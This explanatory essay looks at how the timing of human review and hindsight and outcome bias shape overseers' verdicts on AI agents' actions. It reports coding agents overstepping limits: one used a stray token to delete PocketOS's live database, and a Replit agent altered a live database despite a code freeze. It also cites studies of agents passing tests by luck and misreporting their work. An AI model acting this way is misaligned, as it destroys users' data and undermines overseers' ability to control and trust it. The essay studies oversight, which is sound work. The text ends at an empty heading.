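# How the timing of human review shapes the verdicts overseers give on AI agents' actions

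## When an agent's action can be judged, and what a verdict should measure

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or sending messages. People supervise agents largely by judging their actions. They can judge an action before it runs, just afterwards, when some of its effects have appeared, or when the whole matter is over. They may judge the same action differently at each of these points because what they know and remember changes. The timing matters because developers train agents on these judgements and companies use them to decide how much an agent may do unattended.

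Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to merge duplicate customer records in a live database that a company's customers are using. The agent reads the table structure, writes a plan, tries the merge on a copy, runs it on the live data, checks that the company's application still works and reports back. A run is everything from the instruction to the final result, and a step is a single action within it, such as the merge command. A verdict is an approval, rating, label or accusation that an overseer attaches to a step or a run. The oversight signal is all the verdicts together, once somebody uses them to train, correct, permit or stop the agent.

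*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, updates an internal state hₜ and takes an action aₜ, given the user's goal g and constraints c. The observation is partial. Relevant information may be out of date or out of view, and some facts appear only after a command has run. In the merge, the duplicate records might feed a billing job that runs at midnight, and the table structure wouldn't show it. At three in the afternoon the agent can't know this, and a person watching the same screen probably can't either.

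### From the plan to the final outcome

The earliest thing a reviewer can judge is the agent's plan. This is a form of foresight review, which means judging a step before anyone knows its consequences. The reviewer has the developer's instruction and the agent's description of what it will do, and there is nothing to undo yet. But the agent may not do what it planned. For example, it may plan to test a merge on a copy, then run the command on the original. Even so, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

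A reviewer judging a single step sees the actual command and can check which database it names and whether a recent backup exists. Refusing delays the work by a few minutes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted part of their judging from before the step to during and after it.

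How much a verdict given just after a step can achieve depends on the underlying software. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the product when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

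*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that anyone who deleted the same volume from the company's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion sent through the API, as the agent's was, ran immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. A reviewer who spots the command a minute late can now cancel the deletion, whereas before they could only call for help or assign blame.

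Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified each action separately, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over several steps.

Interim review takes place when only some of an action's results are known. PocketOS's customers had lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had contacted lawyers and was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry dated 27 April, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane announced the same day, as Tom's Hardware reported, that Railway had recovered the data. Anyone who judged how serious the agent's action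 was from the results available that morning was relying on a loss that turned out to be temporary.

Hindsight review judges a step after its final outcome is known, when the reviewer has the most information and the fewest options. The reviewer can only repair the damage and work out which steps caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment. Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where the condition that enabled it entered the system. At PocketOS, the failure became visible at the delete command, but the token behind that command gave access to the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's own set-up process made that broad token the easiest one to create. Knowing that the database was deleted does not settle how much of the fault lies with the agent's step, the token or the missing delay.

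### Decision quality and outcome

On the usual view in decision analysis, recovering the data did not make the agent's decision any better. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known when it was made. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision analyst Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". One judges a bet by the stakes and the odds. The agent ran a destructive command on a volume without checking what the volume held, and that was a bad bet whether or not Railway had a spare copy.

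A reviewer can sometimes see the fault in an action without knowing its result. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent changed the live database anyway and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. A reviewer who knew only about the freeze and the command could condemn that step, and would need the number of lost records only to assess the damage.

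Two biases can let a decision's result affect the verdict on the decision. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Suppose the merge breaks the midnight billing job. A reviewer with hindsight bias comes to think that anyone could have predicted the failure. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the risk was one in twenty and worth taking, and still mark the agent down. Baron and Hershey treat these as separate effects, with hindsight bias changing the verdict through the judged probability and outcome bias changing it directly. Both can occur in the same review.

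### A thousand changes to a live database

A hypothetical example shows how judging by results alone can mislead. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to live databases. In 500 of them, the agent confirms the target, takes a backup and tests on a copy, and 95% of these changes succeed. In the other 500, the agent skips those steps, and 80% still succeed because most database changes do no harm.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
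|---|---|---|---|
| Careful changes | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Careless changes | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who approves every change that succeeds and condemns every change that fails will approve 875 changes, of which 400 are careless, and condemn 125, of which 25 are careful. That reviewer judges the quality of the decision correctly in 575 of the 1,000 cases, compared with about 500 for a coin toss.

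Most of the reviewer's errors are wrong approvals, and this problem gets worse as systems get safer. Consider a reviewer who approves every change that succeeds, in a set of 1,000 changes of which half are careless. If careful changes succeeded 99.9% of the time and careless ones 99%, the reviewer would see only five or six failures, and nearly half of the approved changes would be careless.

Real runs show the same pattern, though the proportions depend heavily on what counts as careless. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs whose final code passed its tests. It classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning runs that reached working code after retrying blindly, skipping verification or repeatedly breaking what already worked. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The 10.7% is a loose measure of bad decisions. The software scores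 each run largely by its resemblance to other successful runs on the same task, so an unusual but sound solution could score badly, and some of what it marks down is merely untidy.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a stricter test and found far more violations. It took a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers, and checked whether the agent in each successful case had also followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. Counting violations also changed how the models ranked. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61% on plain success, but lost 16% to 27% once violations counted.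 An AI judge made these assessments, and the researchers confirmed about 94% of them when they reviewed all 131 airline cases by hand. The test treats a small misstatement as severely as a forbidden refund, which raises the totals.

### When a failure is fair evidence

None of this makes outcomes worthless. A reviewer who sees only that a change failed, and knows nothing of how the agent went about it, has good reason to suspect carelessness. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

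P(careless | failure) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80

The failure raises the chance of carelessness from 50% to 80%. Careless changes fail four times as often as careful ones, so a failure multiplies the odds of carelessness by four. Careless changes succeed 80% of the time and careful ones 95%, so a success multiplies the odds by about 0.84, which lowers the chance only to 46%.

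Another reviewer might have read the commands, seen the backup and the test on a copy, and learned everything else that bears on the quality of the change. For this reviewer, the chance of carelessness was zero before the result came in, and multiplying it by four leaves it at zero. The reviewer already knows about whatever makes careless changes fail more often, so the failure adds no information about the quality of the change. Lowering the verdict because of the failure would therefore be outcome bias.

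Baron and Hershey draw the same boundary. They call what only the decision maker knew Actor Information, and what both the decision maker and the judge knew Joint Information. An outcome can properly change the verdict on a single decision if it gives the judge evidence of Actor Information. If the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome should not affect the verdict.

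Most reviewers fall between the two. One who has skimmed the log and puts the chance of carelessness at 10% should raise it to about 31% after a failure. This substantial increase is justified, but the agent is still more likely to have been careful than careless. The reviewer's initial estimate matters as much as the failure does. If only 50 of the 1,000 changes were careless, a failure would raise the chance of carelessness from 5% to about 17%, and a reviewer who judged every failed change careless would be wrong five times out of six.

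Psychologists have argued over how far this reasoning applies. Hershey and Baron (1992) held that research on judgement by outcomes had often failed to establish that such judgement was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of that fallacy is to conclude that a database change was careless because it failed and careless changes tend to fail. The failure does support that conclusion to a degree, provided the reviewer has some idea of how often careless and careful changes fail and how common carelessness is. People reviewing agents will often have none of these numbers.

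When an agent acts repeatedly, its past outcomes can also legitimately be used to predict later ones. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. If the mix of red and black is unknown, each draw is evidence about the next, which isn't true of an ordinary deck reshuffled each time. An agent new to a company is like the deck of unknown mix, so its record is informative, but only slowly. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be always careful or always careless, with the success rates above. After ten straight successes, the chance that it is careless is still about 15%, and it takes 18 to bring that below 5%.

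Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. One model "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. But the guide is about tests that start from a clean environment each time and repeat each task, so a failure does little harm and the results can be usefully averaged. On a live database, a failure can do lasting damage, and there are no repeated trials to average. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* draws a similar distinction. It argues that outcomes can be the best guide where people can safely learn by trial and error, and that expected value beforehand is the better standard where they can't,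 or where they already know a good deal about the odds.

Even in testing, the measured outcome can be wrong. Anthropic describes a model that scored 42% on a benchmark until a researcher found, among other faults, that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive set-up. Anthropic's guide recommends reading the record of the run to see whether the failure was fair, which amounts to checking the outcome against the model's decisions.

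Someone reviewing an agent can probably get nearer to the full view than someone reviewing a surgeon, since an agent's log can hold every command and every reply. In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to use these logs because finished code and passing tests do not adequately show the assumptions an agent made along the way. They add that a log alone does not establish that a decision was justified. To judge that, the reviewer also needs to know what the agent had permission to do and what it could have checked.

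An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than its log. When asked about the deletion afterward, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Live Science cautions that such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation. As a record of the decision, the statement has the same faults as any account written after the outcome is known.

### Where verdicts go, and what can spoil them

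Some verdicts become training data. Sahoo and colleagues note that several collections of coding-agent runs keep any run that passed its tests, regardless of how it passed. Filtering the thousand changes this way would produce a training set of 875 examples, 46% of them careless. Approvals given in advance are no safer to train on if the overseer wasn't paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when developers count a tired overseer's quick approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

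Other verdicts serve as permission for later actions. For example, a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands in a row might turn on automatic approval, so the earlier verdicts stand in for new ones. Whether that is wise depends on what the developer was judging. If they checked each command, the approvals are evidence about the agent's decisions. If they only noticed that nothing broke, the approvals are a record of good outcomes, and it takes a long run of those to show that failures are rare.

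Outcomes matter more when a verdict assigns blame. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, because it is hard to find out what they knew and the damage is a clue to their negligence. A company that has lost three days of bookings also has a claim to compensation, even if the decision was sensible. A single label can't serve both to improve or restrict an agent and to settle who pays, because the first purpose requires measuring decision quality and the second also requires considering the damage.

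A verdict can misjudge decision quality for three reasons. First, a reviewer who judges the merge before it runs has to predict its effects, and may approve a command that will break the billing job or block a sound one that looks alarming. Second, reviewers forget. This affects memory-based ratings, which reviewers give some time after watching the work, without looking at it again. On Friday, the reviewer may remember that Monday's merge was slow but forget that the agent took a backup first. Rereading the log would correct this. Third, the reviewer may know the outcome. This is harder to correct, because a reviewer who has learned that the billing job failed cannot unlearn it, and has to estimate how the decision would have looked without that knowledge.

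## Judging a decision once its result is known: the experiments of Fischhoff and of Baron and Hershey

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on how well people can put aside an outcome they already know. He gave students in Israel short accounts of real events they were unlikely to have heard of. One described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which broke out in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the ground suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and had trouble even finding the enemy in the mountains. All but one suffered minor defeats. The account stopped before the war ended.

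Fischhoff randomly divided the readers into five groups. One group read only the account. The other four also read a sentence giving the result of the war, which was different for each group, so three of the four results were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each result had been, given the account. The table gives the averages for the 100 students who took the test in English, 20 in each group.

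| Result of the war | Estimate by readers with no ending | Estimate by readers who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every outcome looked more probable to the people who thought it had happened. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. The estimate rose in all 24 of his comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the estimates tended to rise most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

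The ending also changed which facts readers considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each part of the account from 1 to 7. Those who believed that the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those given no ending gave it 4.28. Someone reading an agent's log after the billing job has failed may likewise treat a passing mention of billing as important, even though nobody would have noticed it at the time.

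These results don't prove that anyone made a mistake. As Fischhoff points out, a person who had seen four identical wars, two of them Gurkha victories, would be right to put the chance of a Gurkha victory above 50% after learning that the Gurkhas had won a fifth. So he ran two more experiments in which the ending should have made no difference. In one, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. This instruction barely helped, as their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points above those of people who really didn't know. In the other, students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

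Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. They tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the visits. The estimates they recalled were too high for events they believed had happened and too low for events that hadn't.

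Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into what else they know about a case, usually without noticing, and then can't reconstruct their earlier view. He also suggested that they may reason backwards from the result. This may hide the other ways events could have gone, just as solving a maze from the exit hides the places where one could have got lost on the way in.

### Later evidence on hindsight bias

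Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reran the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the ending, with 890 participants. They found the bias, with an average Cohen's d of 0.60. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. In a second study, with 608 people, they repeated a related experiment about the results of scientific experiments, from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), and found an average d of 0.40.

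Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference between judgements made with and without the ending. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. If they used five equal groups, as Fischhoff had, each group had about 86 people. Groups of that size would detect an effect as large as the one in the 2021 replication almost every time, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why they found no reliable difference.

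FORRT, an open-science network, runs a catalogue of replications that lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024). Both failed replications also tested for a link with depressive symptoms, and the wording of their main results is nearly the same, so they may not be independent.

Two meta-analyses give steadier estimates of the effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of r = 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are similar when put on the same scale. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35.

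An effect of this size is easy to miss in any one person. If d is 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. The share ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

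The average effect of 0.39 may be too high for someone reviewing a failed database merge, which is a real event with a bad outcome. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects with trivia questions than with real events or case histories, and larger effects with neutral outcomes than with good or bad ones. Also, only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished, and if researchers tend not to publish null results, the true average is lower than 0.39.

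Hindsight bias sometimes reverses. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Yopchick and Kim about an invented battle between two armies. Participants learned who had won and guessed what a reader who didn't know would have expected. When they also learned that the winning army had better discipline, they showed the usual bias. When the better-disciplined army lost, they guessed that uninformed readers would find its defeat less likely than those readers actually did. So the bias seems to need a fact that explains the result. The log of a long run will often contain one, since it includes so many small irregularities.

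Bernstein and colleagues also distinguish three things that researchers have called hindsight bias: misremembering one's own forecast, feeling that the result was inevitable, and feeling that one could have foreseen it. The three do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the same outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before learning them. A reviewer could therefore falsely remember having doubts about a merge and still sincerely call its failure a surprise.

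There is also some evidence that people can set aside a known outcome when making a judgement. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew what had happened first gave that outcome an average probability of 59%. When new instructions asked the same people for a foresight judgement, their average fell to 49%, about the same as that of participants given foresight instructions from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff's finding that his students could hardly adjust at all. Part of the apparent hindsight bias may come from how people understand the question.

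Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings. The evidence as a whole supports a real but modest average effect, which varies a good deal with the task and can be absent in a particular sample.

### The bypass operation

Fischhoff's students judged only how likely events were. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania whether people had decided well, mostly in medical cases. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have this operation die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

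The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that both choices were equally good. The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. Judged by average life expectancy, the operation seems the better choice. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, a man of 55 can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. A patient who dreaded dying in surgery might still sensibly refuse. But an 8% death rate already means that about one operation in twelve ends in death, so learning that this was one of them is no reason to change one's judgment of the decision.

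The students still rated the same decision differently depending on its result. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 after success and −0.05 after the patient's death. They also rated versions in which the patient decided, as well as cases about a liver operation and diagnostic tests. Across all pairs that differed only in the result, the successful version scored an average of 0.70 points higher. Each student saw both versions of every case at different points in the questionnaire, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs.

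Someone reviewing real work sees only one outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) came closer to that situation in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Before continuing, participants had to correctly answer questions about who had made the decision, what share of patients died and how the operation turned out.

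| Who decided, and the result | Average rating, 1988 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician, death | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, death | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the effect size (d) was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, roughly two to three times the average for hindsight bias. Even so, people rated the physician whose patient died slightly above zero on average, on the "correct" side of the scale. Ratings of the physician also varied more after a death (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84), so some people evidently stood by the decision while others condemned it.

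The replication used only one medical story, so its large effects may not carry over to other decisions. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from praise after a success and how much from criticism after a death. The distinction matters for oversight because inflated approval and excessive blame would distort an agent's training in different ways.

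Readers of the bypass experiment might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey turned to simple gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Readers rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. The choice to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Taking the $200 averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Likewise, a reviewer who learns that a command would have been harmless might mark an agent down for stopping to ask permission.

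Another of their experiments tested how far people would trust a decision maker in future. Each student imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards, where drawing a red card would win them both $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of colors. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch. So a classmate who switched after losing had made a better decision than one who switched after winning.

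Of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. A developer faces much the same decision when considering whether to give an agent more freedom after a few good results.

People who said that outcomes should not count still rated decisions higher after good outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher ratings after successes. In the replication, most people said that they should take the outcome into account, with average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that they probably or definitely should not,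 and they still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after death (0.96), a d of 0.64. This estimate is rough because the group was small, and its 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

### How hindsight bias can feed into blame

Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities so that hindsight bias could not explain their results. In ordinary reviews nobody states them, and hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up. Suppose that, before the merge, a reviewer would have put the chance of breaking the billing job at 5%, and that the company accepts risks of up to 8%. If learning of the failure doubles the odds in the reviewer's mind, as being told an ending did on average for Fischhoff's readers, the 5% becomes about 9.5% and the merge seems to have exceeded the company's limit. If the reviewer also marks the agent down because the merge failed, the reviewer has counted the failure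 twice.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether judgments of probability affect blame in this way, using ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the first, 169 participants read about a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

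People who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, and that Ms Russel had had weaker reasons to expect a dry year. They also rated her more negligent, meaning that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and blamed her more. Kneer and Skoczeń then tested how much of the flood's effect on blame came from its effect on these other judgements. Once they controlled for people's views of her reasons and her negligence, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

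This result differs from the bypass case, where the outcome changed ratings even though everyone had read the true risk. It suggests that when the risk is open to interpretation, much of what looks like outcome bias could come from hindsight bias, with the outcome changing people's estimates of the risk and those estimates changing how much they blame. The evidence that the estimates came before the blame is weaker. Participants answered the probability questions before the blame questions, but they had already read the ending, so some may have decided to blame Ms Russel first and then picked a probability to match.

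### Whether judging by the outcome is an error

Baron and Hershey accepted that an outcome can be fair evidence of a decision's quality for a judge who lacks some of the facts, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. They noted that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. They thought people learn a useful rule of thumb, that bad results suggest bad decisions, and then keep applying it when they already have the facts.

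Hershey and Baron (1992) used the same reasoning to criticise other people's research, since participants whose ratings follow outcomes may be drawing sensible conclusions about what the decision maker knew. In his reply, Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That is true if they only want to describe verdicts, but anyone who wants to correct a verdict has to settle the question.

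Some philosophers have defended hindsight judgements more generally, including Brian Hedden in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019). One argument is that people are often unsure how strongly their evidence pointed to a result, so if the result happens, they can reasonably suspect that the evidence pointed to it more strongly than they had thought. Some experimental evidence also links hindsight bias to learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned facts in some field misremembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth, but also got better at estimating new cases.

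This argument weakens some of the experiments' findings more than others. Nobody knows the true odds of the war in Nepal, so part of the 10.8-point rise could be sensible learning. But when Fischhoff's students guessed what other students had answered, their guesses could be checked against the actual answers, and learning an ending made the guesses less accurate. These mistakes may have been reasonable, since the students could not know that most of the endings were false, but even reasonable mistakes are a problem for a developer who trains an agent on reviewers' verdicts.

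Readers could learn much less from the outcome in the bypass case, because they knew the 8% figure. They could learn something from a death only if they doubted that figure, and Baron and Hershey concede that some participants may have doubted it. It is hard to see what anyone could have learned from the result of a fair roulette wheel.

Philosophers call a version of this dispute the problem of moral luck. When two people behave in the same way and one of them happens to cause a death, many of us want to blame that person more. Yet we also tend to think that people are responsible only for what they can control. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested how widespread the first reaction is. In their story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes while they answer the phone. Anna comes back to find her son drowned,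 while Beth's son is still standing where she left him.

Among 196 people who each read about only one mother, those who read about Anna judged the act more wrong and less permissible, and the mother more blameworthy and deserving of more punishment, than those who read about Beth did. Another 95 people read about and rated both mothers, and the great majority gave Anna and Beth the same ratings for wrongness, blame and permissibility.

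Kneer and Skoczeń treat this contrast as evidence of bias. They found that outcomes had a much larger effect when people judged one case alone than when they could compare two, and concluded that people do not endorse the difference on reflection. The argument is good, but seeing two cases side by side may also put pressure on people to look consistent. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the bypass replication, where most participants said outright that outcomes should count. However, each participant had seen only one ending, and it was unclear whether the question was about the physician's reasoning or the whole episode.

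Kneer and Machery point out that negligence, in criminal law and in most ethical theories, depends on the risk as it stood at the time of the act. This holds even if, as the defenders of hindsight argue, it may be rational to conclude after an accident that the danger was greater than it had seemed. Ms Russel's reasons for expecting a dry year were no better or worse on the night of the downpour than the day before. After a failed merge, a reviewer can therefore raise the estimated risk of similar merges without judging the agent that ran the failed one more harshly.

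Kneer and Machery found that outcomes affect punishment more than they affect the other three judgements. In the flood experiment, people's views of probability and negligence explained only about a third of the flood's effect on punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that people usually assign heavy punishment for an accident only when they think the person was negligent and the result was bad. Kneer and Skoczeń call the effect of outcomes on blame a bias, but they do not say the same of punishment. Many people seem to believe, on reflection, that someone who has caused a death deserves a heavier penalty than someone who was equally careless but caused no harm.

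## Professional reviewers of identical work: anesthesiologists and audit supervisors

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Professionals know what competent work looks like, so they might pay less attention to how it turned out. Researchers have tested this in medicine and auditing, where experienced people routinely judge colleagues' work from written records, much as a developer judges an agent's run from its log.

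### Doctors judging doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which something went wrong under anesthesia and injured the patient. For each case they wrote a copy that changed only the severity of the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or a permanent injury with a temporary one. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Each reviewer saw only one version of any case, and none knew what the study was testing.

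Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Severity had a statistically significant effect in 15 of the 21 cases.

Making the change in both directions was a good precaution. Careless anesthesia presumably causes more permanent injuries than careful anesthesia, so even unbiased reviewers would give worse ratings to real cases with worse injuries. Here, the same description of care got worse ratings whenever the injury was permanent.

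The effect may also have been present in the other six cases. If Caplan and colleagues split the reviewers evenly, about 56 people rated each version, and with groups that small, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily fall short of statistical significance. Every patient in the study also came to some harm, so the study compared bad outcomes with worse ones and did not measure how reviewers would have rated the same care after an uneventful operation.

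A second opinion may not help much. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney about related work in which pairs of reviewers independently examined the same malpractice claims. The reviewers agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary. They agreed more when it was permanent, but Cheney's group thought this could simply reflect a greater tendency to condemn care that preceded a permanent injury. Similarly, two developers who both condemn an agent's failed merge may be reacting to the failure rather than confirming each other's reading of the log.

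Doctors who supervise trainees show a similar effect. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a June 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center each read six cases with an ambiguous diagnosis. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient, the supervisors rated the trainees' decisions 6.26 on average after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

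They also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes, though most of their feedback was about the trainee's process. So a reviewer can criticize only the steps someone took while the outcome still affects the score. Likewise, a developer's comment that an agent "should have looked at the billing job" may look like a judgement of the agent's process but be heavily influenced by the failure.

There is also evidence that outcomes matter less when the quality of the work is clear. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024) covered 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. They rated the care in four cases, and in three they gave lower ratings after a bad outcome than after a good one. In the fourth, about a patient with a headache, the researchers had written the care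 to be excellent, and the doctors rated it about the same whatever the outcome. One case can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that reviewers would rely less on the outcome when they can see that every step was right.

This study also included versions that gave no outcome, which the online replication of the bypass experiment lacked. In the three affected cases, doctors rated the care lower after a bad outcome than when they didn't know the outcome. So at least part of the gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes came from doctors judging the care more harshly when the outcome was bad.

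### The auditor who finds nothing

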